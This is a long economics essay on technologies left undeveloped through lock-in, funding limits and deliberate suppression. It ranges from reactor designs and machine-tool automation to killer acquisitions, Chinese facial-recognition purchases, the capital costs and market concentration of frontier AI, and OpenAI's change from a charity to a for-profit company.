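A technology can also go undeveloped because a rival got ahead of it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analyses technologies that improve as more people adopt them, for instance because engineers learn from how they are used. Economists call this increasing returns.

In an example based on one of Arthur's, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. Each adoption of A raises the payoff to its next adopter by 0.1, and each adoption of B raises B's by 0.3. The first person chooses A. The second can get 10.1 from A but still only 4 from B, so they also choose A, as does everyone after them. A hundred adopters of A receive 1,495 between them, which is 390 less than the 1,885 they would have received if all of them had chosen B, even though each person made the best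 choice available at the time.

A small subsidy soon stops working. After 50 adoptions of A, A is worth 15 to the next adopter and B is still worth 4, so a government would have to offer more than 11 to persuade even one person to choose B.

B is slow to get started in this example, but lock-in can also happen between evenly matched technologies. An earlier version of the model, in Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, has two kinds of adopter with opposite tastes who arrive in random order. Suppose half of them would get a payoff 2 higher from B than from A if both were equally widespread, and each adoption of a technology raises its payoff by 0.5. Once A is more than 4 adoptions ahead, even the people who prefer B choose A. One of the technologies eventually gets such a lead, and the order in which adopters arrive determines which one.

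A funder pursuing its own goals can also give a technology its early lead. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, applies the theory to the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to carry away heat and slow down neutrons. Rival designs used gas or heavy water. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. But the US Navy had adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines, so light water had a large head start when a civilian market appeared. Cowan considers light water inferior to other designs and attributes its dominance largely to this head start.

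Civilian nuclear power in the US drew on the navy's people as well as its reactor design. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team adapted an aircraft carrier's reactor for the first US nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, and had it running in less than four years. The engineer who led that work took charge of the government's reactor development division in 1964.

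The naval head start is well documented, but it is much harder to show that light water is the inferior design. Light-water reactors had decades of improvement that rival designs never received, and nobody knows how good a gas-cooled or heavy-water reactor would have become with the same money. The navy also got the submarine engine it paid for, and had little reason to ask which design would suit a power station.

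### Is inferior lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think economists have been too quick to see mistakes in such histories. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that an early choice can last without doing harm, like driving on the left, or can turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that another option was better, and if there was a feasible way to get it.

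They argue that this is unlikely because the knowledge would be worth money. Suppose someone owns B in the example above and can charge later users. The owner could pay the first adopter 6, the second 5.7 and so on until B's payoff reached 10, which takes 20 adoptions. This would cost 63 and create a gain of 390. The owner of A could offer discounts too, but B creates more value overall, so its owner can afford larger discounts.

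Their best case is home video. Sony's Betamax had the early lead over VHS, although people often cite VHS's victory as a case of an inferior format winning because it happened to get ahead. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with a larger cassette and a four-hour recording time, twice Betamax's, and was outselling it within months. In a survey of the field, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies lack empirical support in private markets, though they add that less is known about lock-in elsewhere.

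This reply is strong when somebody owns the better technology and can raise the money to promote it. Arthur assumed that nobody owned the technologies, so they were open to all and no one could set their price. The owner of B needs 63 before earning anything back, which is again the problem of raising *K*. If B has no owner, nobody can recover the 63. Railway gauges are a standard without an owner. The economic history article *Path Dependence* describes how a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it, and how railways often kept an inherited gauge even when their engineers preferred another.

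Liebowitz and Margolis also set a demanding standard, because they say that no better option was really available if a switch would cost too much to organise. This is reasonable for deciding whether a market failed. But a useful technology can be missing without any market failure, and the people who would have benefited from it still go without. The choice of light water reactors may well be such a case. It also lies largely outside the private markets that Liebowitz and Margolis studied, because a navy and a government made the early decisions.

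### A test for unbuilt technologies

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any technology that has been proposed but not built. The questions are based on the rule for what a funder builds, with one added about people who block the technology.

| Question | Evidence for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did it fail technically? | Well-funded prototypes or trials did not work. |
| Did it lack buyers? | People who could afford it preferred what they already had, even at a low price. |
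| Did it lack a way to earn? | People would benefit, but they cannot pay, rivals can copy it cheaply or the patent runs out too soon. |
| Did it cost more than any funder could pay? | Funders accepted that it would be profitable but could not raise the sum. |
| Did somebody block it? | A ruler or an established company banned it, bought it up or withheld something it needed. |

A technology can be missing for more than one reason, and funders' explanations are weak evidence, since "the science isn't ready" is easier to say than "we couldn't make money from it". The most convincing evidence comes from changing one condition while the others stay the same, as surrogate endpoints did for blood cancers. A promise to buy a vaccine that does not yet exist can also do this. If developers come forward, the lack of reward was probably what held them back.

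Gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors, the rivals to the light-water reactor, both worked and had some buyers. Their most likely obstacle was the cost of catching up with the light-water design, on which the US Navy had already spent heavily, though no one has shown that catching up would have been worth the money.

Budish and colleagues imagine a vaccine that men would receive at 20 to prevent prostate cancer, which mostly strikes after 50. It would have plenty of buyers, but a trial that waited for the cancers to appear would take about 30 years and the patent would expire after 20, so no company could expect to earn its money back. The vaccine could therefore go undeveloped without anyone blocking it. Nobody knows whether such a vaccine is technically possible, and companies have little reason to fund the research needed to find out.

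## Have owners and rulers chosen technologies for the control they give?

A factory owner who installs a machine because it weakens a union may want power over the workers, or may just want to pay them less. Either motive leads to the same machine, so we can learn little about the owner's motive from the choice alone.

Evidence that an owner picked the less productive machine also doesn't settle whether the owner wanted control for its own sake. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, treats a choice of technology as partly a choice about how a society divides its resources. Suppose a machine that workers program yields 100, of which the owner keeps 30. A machine that managers program yields 90, but the owner keeps 40 because the workers can't bargain as hard. The owner buys the second machine because it brings in 10 more for the owner, even though society loses 10.

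The benefit of control therefore shows clearly only when people give up some of their own income for power. For example, an owner might choose a machine that gives them more control but earns them less, or a ruler or company might block a technology that would have made them richer.

### Machinists, managers and the US Air Force

The best-known argument that technologies have been chosen for control concerns machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. Noble's history *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984) describes two ways of automating them that American engineers developed after the Second World War.

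With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on tape, so that the machine could repeat them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out every movement from the blueprint and put them on tape as numbers. Noble compares record-playback to a piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to a loom that weaves a pattern from punched cards.

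Engineers at General Electric demonstrated record-playback in 1947. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about the same as the template-following machines then on sale, and it needed no computer. But the company had lost a bitter strike in 1946, and its managers were trying to regain control of the shop floor. After 1949 the company stopped promoting record-playback and turned to numerical control. Noble concludes that record-playback failed because it depended on the workers' knowledge and so left them with power. Earl Troup, one of the company's engineers, recalled that the machinist would still have controlled the machine's speed, the number of cuts and the output.

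Both systems promised to save skilled labour, so this is close to a choice between two similarly profitable designs, but not quite one. A consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress found in 1968 that where machinists recorded the programs themselves, they kept their old pay as well as their control. Another General Electric engineer recalled that Bethlehem Steel had asked for an automatic grinding machine because its operators were holding output down to, say, eight finished rolls a day. A manager with that complaint wants control as a way to get more rolls. Much of this testimony is also engineers' memories, some thirty years old, of what other people wanted.

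Noble's critics point out that record-playback could only repeat what a machinist could already do. Some aircraft parts need a cutter that moves along five axes at once, which is too many to steer by hand. Noble answers that machinists could do more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs. His figures for a large Air Force order support him. Only 5 of the 105 machines had five axes, and 42 were existing machines that had until then followed a physical template, a movement that record-playback could also have recorded. Accuracy was a better objection, because the motors introduced one error during recording and another during playback, and aircraft companies wanted far more precision than existing machines could offer.

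The Air Force's order also makes it hard to tell how much managers would have paid for control over their machinists, because those who wanted it got it at public expense. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed numerical control with Air Force money and demonstrated it in 1952. Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the early commercial systems, recalled that MIT's work up to 1955 had not persuaded any aerospace company to risk its own funds. The Air Force then ordered the 105 machines for its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Rosenberg estimated that this brought public spending on the technology to more than $62 million. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts, and it wanted compatible machines so that it could move production between plants in a war.

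Record-playback had no such backer. In Canada, Eric Leaver built a similar system in 1947 after rejecting numerical control as too expensive and complex. His company had started with $10,000 and couldn't afford to protect the idea with patents. Noble notes that recording was for years the main way to program robots, which fits poorly with his explanation. If managers rejected the method because it gave workers power, they should have rejected it for robots too, unless the workers who trained robots were easier to replace than machinists.

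The Society for the History of Technology recounts that Noble's book divided its readers. In an exchange of letters in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner and Fallows both doubted that numerical control generally reduced workers' skills. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, wrote that the big aerospace plants had fewer than 10 per cent of the machines, and that in small workshops the effect was the opposite. Fallows admired Noble's history but found his pessimism about automation much less convincing.

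Numerical control did raise productivity in the long run. According to *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, industries more exposed to its computerised successors between 1970 and 2010 raised output per worker and cut production jobs, though union members escaped the job losses. The study only compares industries by their exposure to one kind of automation, so it doesn't show how record-playback would have done with the same investment.

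### Did factories win because they were efficient?

A decade before Noble's book, the economist Stephen Marglin made a broader argument in *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974). Before factories, English merchants handed out wool or cotton to families who spun and wove at home. Marglin argues that employers divided this work into small tasks, and later moved it into factories, to gain control over it.

Adam Smith said that dividing up pin-making saves the time workers lose when they switch tasks. Marglin replied that one worker could save most of that time by doing each task for days on end. But a worker who makes only pinheads has nothing to sell, and needs an employer to combine the parts. The factory then let the employer set the hours. If a weaver makes 8 metres of cloth in 8 hours at home and 12 metres in 12 hours at the factory, the employer gets more cloth, but the weaver works no faster.

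The economic historian David Landes replied in 1986 that factories won because they were more productive. Home production was cheap for merchants, who needed no building and few supervisors, and Landes thought only powered machinery could overcome that advantage. He also asked why workers had not hired the machines and expertise themselves and kept the employer's profit. Perhaps they couldn't raise the money, but that would make capital the obstacle.

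Landes better explains why factories spread when they did, because employers had wanted obedient workers long before they had steam engines. Marglin may still be right that supervision was worth something to employers. For example, factories made it harder for workers to keep some of the yarn. Economists who stress the costs of monitoring count this as a gain in efficiency, but stolen yarn still gets used, so part of the employer's gain is the worker's loss.

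In *Knowledge and Power*, Marglin (1984) restates the thesis as a matter of degree, arguing that the division of labour owed more to control than to efficiency. Even on this account, employers wanted control because it made them money. If Marglin is right, society may have ended up with the wrong technology, but no employer had to give up income for power.

### Rulers who feared the railway

A ruler has more to lose than a factory owner. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) model an elite that can block a technology even though it would make the country richer. Innovation often erodes the elite's advantage over challengers, which makes the elite more likely to be replaced. They call this the political replacement effect.

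In their model, elites block technologies mainly when political competition is weak but their own position is still insecure. They rarely do so when competition is strong, because they must keep up with their rivals, or when they are so entrenched that innovation doesn't threaten them.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a railway would raise national income from 100 to 130. The ruler takes a fifth of national income, so his own income would rise from 20 to 26. He also values power itself at 20, and he would lose both if he were overthrown. His expected payoff is the chance that he keeps power, multiplied by the sum of his income and the value he places on power.

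| The ruler's position | Chance of keeping power if he refuses / builds | Payoff if he refuses / builds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched | 100% / 100% | 40 / 46 | builds |
| Strong competition | 60% / 70% | 24 / 32.2 | builds |
| Insecure | 95% / 80% | 38 / 36.8 | refuses |
| Insecure, with a strong enemy abroad | 85% / 80% | 34 / 36.8 | builds |

If the insecure ruler cared only about income, he would compare 19 with 20.8 and build the railway. He refuses because keeping control is worth more to him than the lost profit. In the last row, a foreign enemy makes refusing more dangerous, so he builds. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise find that elites block new technology more when they have more to lose politically, and that threats from abroad can make them block it less.

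They use the model to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary held development back. Francis I of Austria reportedly refused a steam railway because he feared it would bring revolution. In Russia, the finance minister Egor Kankrin opposed railways partly because he thought they would encourage needless travel. Russia had only one short line, from St Petersburg to the tsar's residence at Tsarskoye Selo, until the state began the line to Moscow in the 1840s. The state promoted railways much more seriously after Russia's defeat in the Crimean War in 1856, which fits the last row of the table.

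Fear of revolution does not fully explain these refusals, however. Austria had a steam railway by 1838, three years after Francis died, even though his conservative chancellor Metternich was still in office. Kankrin also thought that railways would waste scarce capital, a reasonable worry in a poor and thinly populated country. Rulers can therefore reject a technology for the same ordinary reasons that investors do.

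### Drug companies that buy a rival's project and stop it

Companies face a commercial version of the replacement effect. Suppose a company earns 100 from a drug, and a smaller firm could spend 30 to develop a rival that would earn 60, with 40 of that taken from the older drug's sales. If the smaller firm developed the rival, it would gain 30 and the established company would be left with 60. If the established company instead bought the project for 35 and shelved it, the smaller firm would get 35 and the company would keep 65. Both firms would be better off, but patients would not get the second drug.

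*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gave such purchases their name. One of its examples is Questcor, which sold the drug Acthar. A vial cost about $40 in 2000, according to Equitable Growth's *Killer acquisitions lead to decreased innovation and competition*. Novartis later began developing a synthetic version, Synacthen. Questcor bought the rights to Synacthen in 2013 and soon stopped developing it, and by 2019 a vial of Acthar cost $39,000. Most of that increase came before 2013, so the purchase protected an already high price.

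To find out how common this is, Cunningham and colleagues compared acquired drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products with those that didn't. An early version of the study covered more than 35,000 projects. The economists report that buyers were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue developing the overlapping ones. If buyers treated all other overlapping projects like the rest of their purchases, they killed nearly a quarter of the overlapping projects. Most acquisitions involve no overlap, so the killed projects account for a smaller share of all pharmaceutical acquisitions, an estimated 5.3 to 7.4 per cent, or about 50 a year.

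The drop in development was concentrated where the buyer faced little competition or its patents had long to run, which is where a new rival would cost it the most. This suggests that buyers were not just continuing the better of two similar projects. The suspect deals also clustered just below the size at which competition authorities would examine them, and buyers who were only dropping weaker projects would have had no reason to keep their deals that small. The estimate leaves out one possible benefit, since the hope of a buyout may encourage people to start drug companies.

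These companies protected their own income by blocking technologies that would have made money for someone else. Killer acquisitions are therefore good evidence that owners suppress useful technologies, but no evidence that they value power for its own sake.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

A ruler can also pay companies to develop the technologies he wants. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues looked for evidence of this in China by combining 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records and the software releases of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

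Police bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, facial-recognition purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Those purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest.

Something else, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore predicted unrest from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Rain or thunder can change whether a protest happens but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. This method gave a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38. However, it splits the data at random, and the median across 100 splits was 0.24, so the larger figures seem partly due to luck.

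The technology also seems to have reduced later protests. Good protest weather normally led to more unrest, but this effect was a quarter smaller where the police had one standard deviation more AI from past purchases, and about half as large where they had built up both AI and cameras. AI that other public bodies had bought made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that well-run local governments simply had both more AI and fewer protests. Still, police forces that buy a lot of AI may differ in other ways, and the result is only weakly significant in two of the four versions of the main test.

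The suppliers also benefited. Within two years of their first police contract after a period of high unrest, they had released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of these products were for commercial customers. The suppliers were also more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another public body, such as a hospital or school, in a place with similar unrest.

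The same comparison is less conclusive about the extra software. Police suppliers released 9.8 more products than suppliers of other public bodies. When Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the size of the company and the contract, the difference fell to 4.0, which chance could explain. They argue that this adjusts for too much, because a large contract is one way police money helps a company. With unrest predicted from the weather, the adjusted difference was 4.1 and statistically significant. It seems safe to say that police contracts led to more software, but it is less clear that they led to much more than other government contracts of the same size.

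Police contracts after high unrest led to at least as much commercial software as police contracts in calmer times. Within these companies, at least, building tools for control did not displace commercial products. But the study covers only facial recognition, as its authors acknowledge, so its data can't show whether the engineers would otherwise have built something more useful in another field.

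### When does control outweigh profit?

None of this evidence shows a private owner clearly giving up income for power. The closest test is the case of the aircraft companies, which would not pay for numerical control themselves. Rulers are more likely to make that sacrifice. An owner who chooses a worse machine loses customers to competitors, while a ruler can make taxpayers bear the cost and may face no competition except from foreign armies.

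A ruler is also unlikely to be compensated for losing power. If a railway adds 30 to national income, his subjects could offer him a generous pension to let them build it, but once he has lost power, he can't make them pay. An owner who sells a company, by contrast, gets the money before handing over control.

The Chinese police contracts show how a government's wish for control can affect companies that don't share it. When a police force pays for facial recognition to give the state more control, the supplier earns ordinary income. Its investors and engineers can then develop tools of political control to make money, just as they would develop software for shops.

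## What does the most capable AI cost, and what has raising the money done to the companies that build it?

A police contract was enough to get a Chinese facial-recognition company to develop new software. Frontier AI needs far more money than any one customer pays in advance, so the labs that train it depend on investors, lenders and suppliers. The money required, *K* in the rule for what a funder builds, is now so large that it affects who can build frontier AI and what they have to give up to get funding.

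### The bill in late 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's parent Meta forecast that their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, would total $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) lists about $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft, and NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* gives the same range for Alphabet. The total is roughly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier, according to New York Times reporting cited in International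 Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

In their most recent quarter, these four and Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and others, spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, according to company filings cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). A year earlier the five had spent $105.8 billion. The latest quarter's spending was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending. Amazon used up $42.4 billion of cash over twelve months, after generating $14.8 billion on the same measure a year before.

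The research group Epoch AI had expected this. From filings up to early 2026, it calculated that capital spending at the five companies was growing by about 70 per cent a year and cash from operations by about 23 per cent. At those rates, their combined spending would exceed their cash from operations around the third quarter. Epoch projected that this would not happen at Alphabet and Meta until 2027, but it happened sooner at both.

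These sums overstate the cost of frontier AI, because the same data centres serve many other customers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, the computing power for training and running AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, the share of the world's chips used by the largest runs would double every year. Some of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs,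 however, so the share is rising more slowly than that.

### The price of a training run

Labs rarely publish what their models cost, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 45 models from the chips each one used and how long they ran, counting hardware depreciation and electricity. The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. For a few models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, they also estimated the full cost of development. Hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent, research staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy only 2 to 6 per cent.

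Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other figures. Compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar spent on chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year, so costs should grow about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49).

Estimates of the current cost disagree more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts a frontier training programme at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and a model of late 2027 at $1 billion to $3 billion. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), which models several scenarios, starts from about $1.5 billion for a 2026 run and reaches $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch's database up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, which is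 only about a doubling each year. However, the chart can include only models whose cost someone has estimated, and labs disclose less than they used to. A frontier run probably costs between several hundred million dollars and $1.5 billion, and the cost probably at least doubles every year.

The final training run is a small part of what a lab spends. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, a $1.5 billion run would be about 4 per cent of a year's spending. The rest pays for experiments, other models and serving customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Building a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front.

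Costs are falling for models behind the frontier. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Few people are therefore kept from building some useful AI by a lack of capital, though nearly everyone lacks the capital to build the most capable kind.

### Why high costs favour a few firms

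Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied standard economics to the costs of foundation models, which are large AI models that the developer or a customer can adapt to many tasks. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and serving another user costs comparatively little. The average cost per user therefore falls as users are added, so a newcomer with few users has a higher average cost than an established rival.

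Suppose a lab spends $3 billion developing a model that it will replace after a year, and each user costs $40 a year to serve. (The figures are invented.) The average cost per user is

$3 billion / *number of users* + $40

| Users | Development cost per user | Serving cost per user | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $300 | $40 | $340 |
| 50 million | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| 200 million | $15 | $40 | $55 |
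| 1 billion | $3 | $40 | $43 |

At a price of $60, a lab with 200 million users makes a profit of $1 billion a year, while a rival with an equally good model and 50 million users loses $2 billion.

The same example shows how rising costs affect the number of firms. At $60, each user contributes $20 towards development, so a lab needs 150 million users to break even, and a market of 600 million people has room for four labs. If development costs rise 3.5-fold, to $10.5 billion, a lab needs 525 million users and there is room for only one. If the market also grows 3.5-fold, there is room for four again. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) consider it unresolved whether costs or revenue will grow faster, and the question remains open.

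How much scale matters also depends on the cost of serving each user. In the example, the lab with 50 million users has an average cost 82 per cent above that of the lab with 200 million. But an AI agent that works for hours uses far more compute than a short chat. If such use raised the cost of serving each user to $400 a year, the gap would shrink to 11 per cent. The case for monopoly would weaken if serving customers took up a growing share of spending, although the lab would still need money for the chips.

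The two papers reach different conclusions. In 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else, Vipra and Korinek saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Their second paper described fierce competition that might later give way to concentration. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) similarly concludes that the structure of AI markets creates serious risks for competition, but that language models have kept improving while their prices have fallen.

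Low prices do not show that competition will last, because companies may be accepting losses now in the hope of a monopoly later. Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of costly competition left one or a few survivors. Two of the forces behind that outcome are weaker in AI, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, and user data is not the main source of improvement. But AI also has a new force, because a lab with better models can use them to develop the next generation faster, and its lead could keep growing if further progress does not become too difficult.

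### Chips, researchers and exclusive deals

A newcomer needs scarce chips and people, as well as money, to reach the frontier. In early 2024, Nvidia held an estimated 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a cluster of 100,000 such chips now costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon and Microsoft are working on theirs.

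Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers tend to go where the compute is, so a lab short of chips also has trouble hiring. New entrants often have to pay more to hire people away from market leaders. Universities have lost out too, as the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, measured how concentrated this hiring is, using some 535 million employment records. The top tenth of firms by hiring took in 56 per cent of the AI workers who changed employers in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. The share for other jobs was higher, at about 83 per cent, but it did not rise. The firms at the centre of the AI hiring network also changed more often. In the United States, about 73 per cent of them stayed there from one year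 to the next, compared with about 91 per cent for other work. The data end in 2022, before the present boom, and include many people who did not work on frontier models.

Labs, cloud companies and chip makers also own stakes in one another or depend on one another through contracts. Microsoft's early investment made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for a time, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI in favour of its own models. In October 2024 OpenAI asked its new investors not to fund its rivals. Its $122 billion funding round of March 2026 included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Amazon has also promised up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon is thus a major backer of two competing labs, and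 Nvidia has invested in a company that buys its chips.

### Borrowing against future revenue

In November 2025, when Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to that plan. Investors provided most of this money without Anthropic having to borrow it directly.

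The largest part paid for chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, will cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors in the largest protected portion, $24 billion, accepted 5.75 per cent interest. Those who lent the last $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise wanted 8.5 per cent. They are also last in line for repayment, so the promise itself saved at most 2.75 percentage points of interest, or about $660 million a year on the $24 billion.

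Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Fluidstack, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Google promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stopped paying rent.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier AI. Anthropic's later growth supports this, since its annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion by May 2026. But its backers had a particular reason to help, because they sell more TPUs when Anthropic builds more. A lab with an equally promising idea that needed few chips could not expect a chip supplier to guarantee its debts. So even if capital is plentiful, raising it this way favours AI that uses a lot of compute.

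### The case for contestable markets

Training several large models to do the same tasks duplicates an enormous cost, so Korinek and Vipra do not propose breaking the industry into many small labs. On efficiency alone, a single producer would be best, but it could charge too much and would hold a great deal of power. They therefore recommend keeping the market contestable, which means that a new firm could realistically enter it. A dominant lab would then have to keep its prices low and its models good, or lose customers to a newcomer.

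In practice, competition authorities would watch for prices set below cost to drive out rivals, exclusive contracts, and takeovers of promising start-ups. Some takeovers may be structured as other kinds of deal. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra also suggest common technical standards that make it easier to switch models, wider access to training data, and public funding for research. If very few companies still produced the most capable models, governments could regulate them like electricity companies, with rules on price, quality and equal access.

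Competition can make AI less safe, because labs under pressure may release models too quickly, while a lab with few rivals can be more cautious. Sharing research or releasing models openly helps newcomers, but may also help people misuse AI. However, INET's *Neural Network Effects* (2024) warns that fewer independent players could mean less diversity in approaches to AI development. This matters for the direction of innovation even if prices stay low, because a handful of labs could agree about what is worth trying.

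xAI is the best evidence that new companies can compete at the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and it had a top-three model 17 months later. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign of how open the market is to anyone willing to spend the money. But Musk is the richest man in the world, and the cost of entry has risen a great deal since 2024. Established labs could not keep out a very rich competitor, which is some protection for their customers, but xAI's example offers little hope to a university or charity.

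### OpenAI: from a charity to an $852 billion company

OpenAI began in 2015 as that sort of charity. Its founders, among them Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity. AGI means AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Musk donated $38 million in OpenAI's early years, which would pay for about eight hours of compute and infrastructure at Anthropic's rate of spending in late 2026.

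By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the compute they needed, and began to discuss a for-profit company. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that they even considered a cryptocurrency. Emails that emerged from Musk's later lawsuits against OpenAI show that the talks turned from money to control. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to him that these terms would give him a path to sole control of AGI, although one purpose of OpenAI was to stop anyone from becoming an AGI dictator. In the same email Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a non-profit.

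These emails come closer to showing a control benefit than anything in the history of factory machinery. Sutskever and Brockman badly needed money, but they were prepared to lose their main donor to stop him from controlling the result. The emails do not show why each person cared about control. Musk and the people who turned him down could each have wanted power, or distrusted others with it. Both sides have also since had good reason to publicise the messages that suit them.

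Musk left the board in 2018. The following year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The deal reportedly capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its investment, with any further profit on that stake going to the non-profit. This was a loose limit by ordinary standards, since Vipra and Korinek note that even the top 1 per cent of American venture capital funds are worth only about 29 times what investors put in. The cap would matter only if AI became extremely profitable, which was the possibility OpenAI's founders had in mind.

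In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. The board's legal control allowed it to dismiss him, but it could not keep the company together without him.

Investors then tied funding to a change in OpenAI's structure. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it committed to becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank disclosed that a commitment of up to $40 billion would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change that October and dropped the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the right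 to appoint the company's board, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

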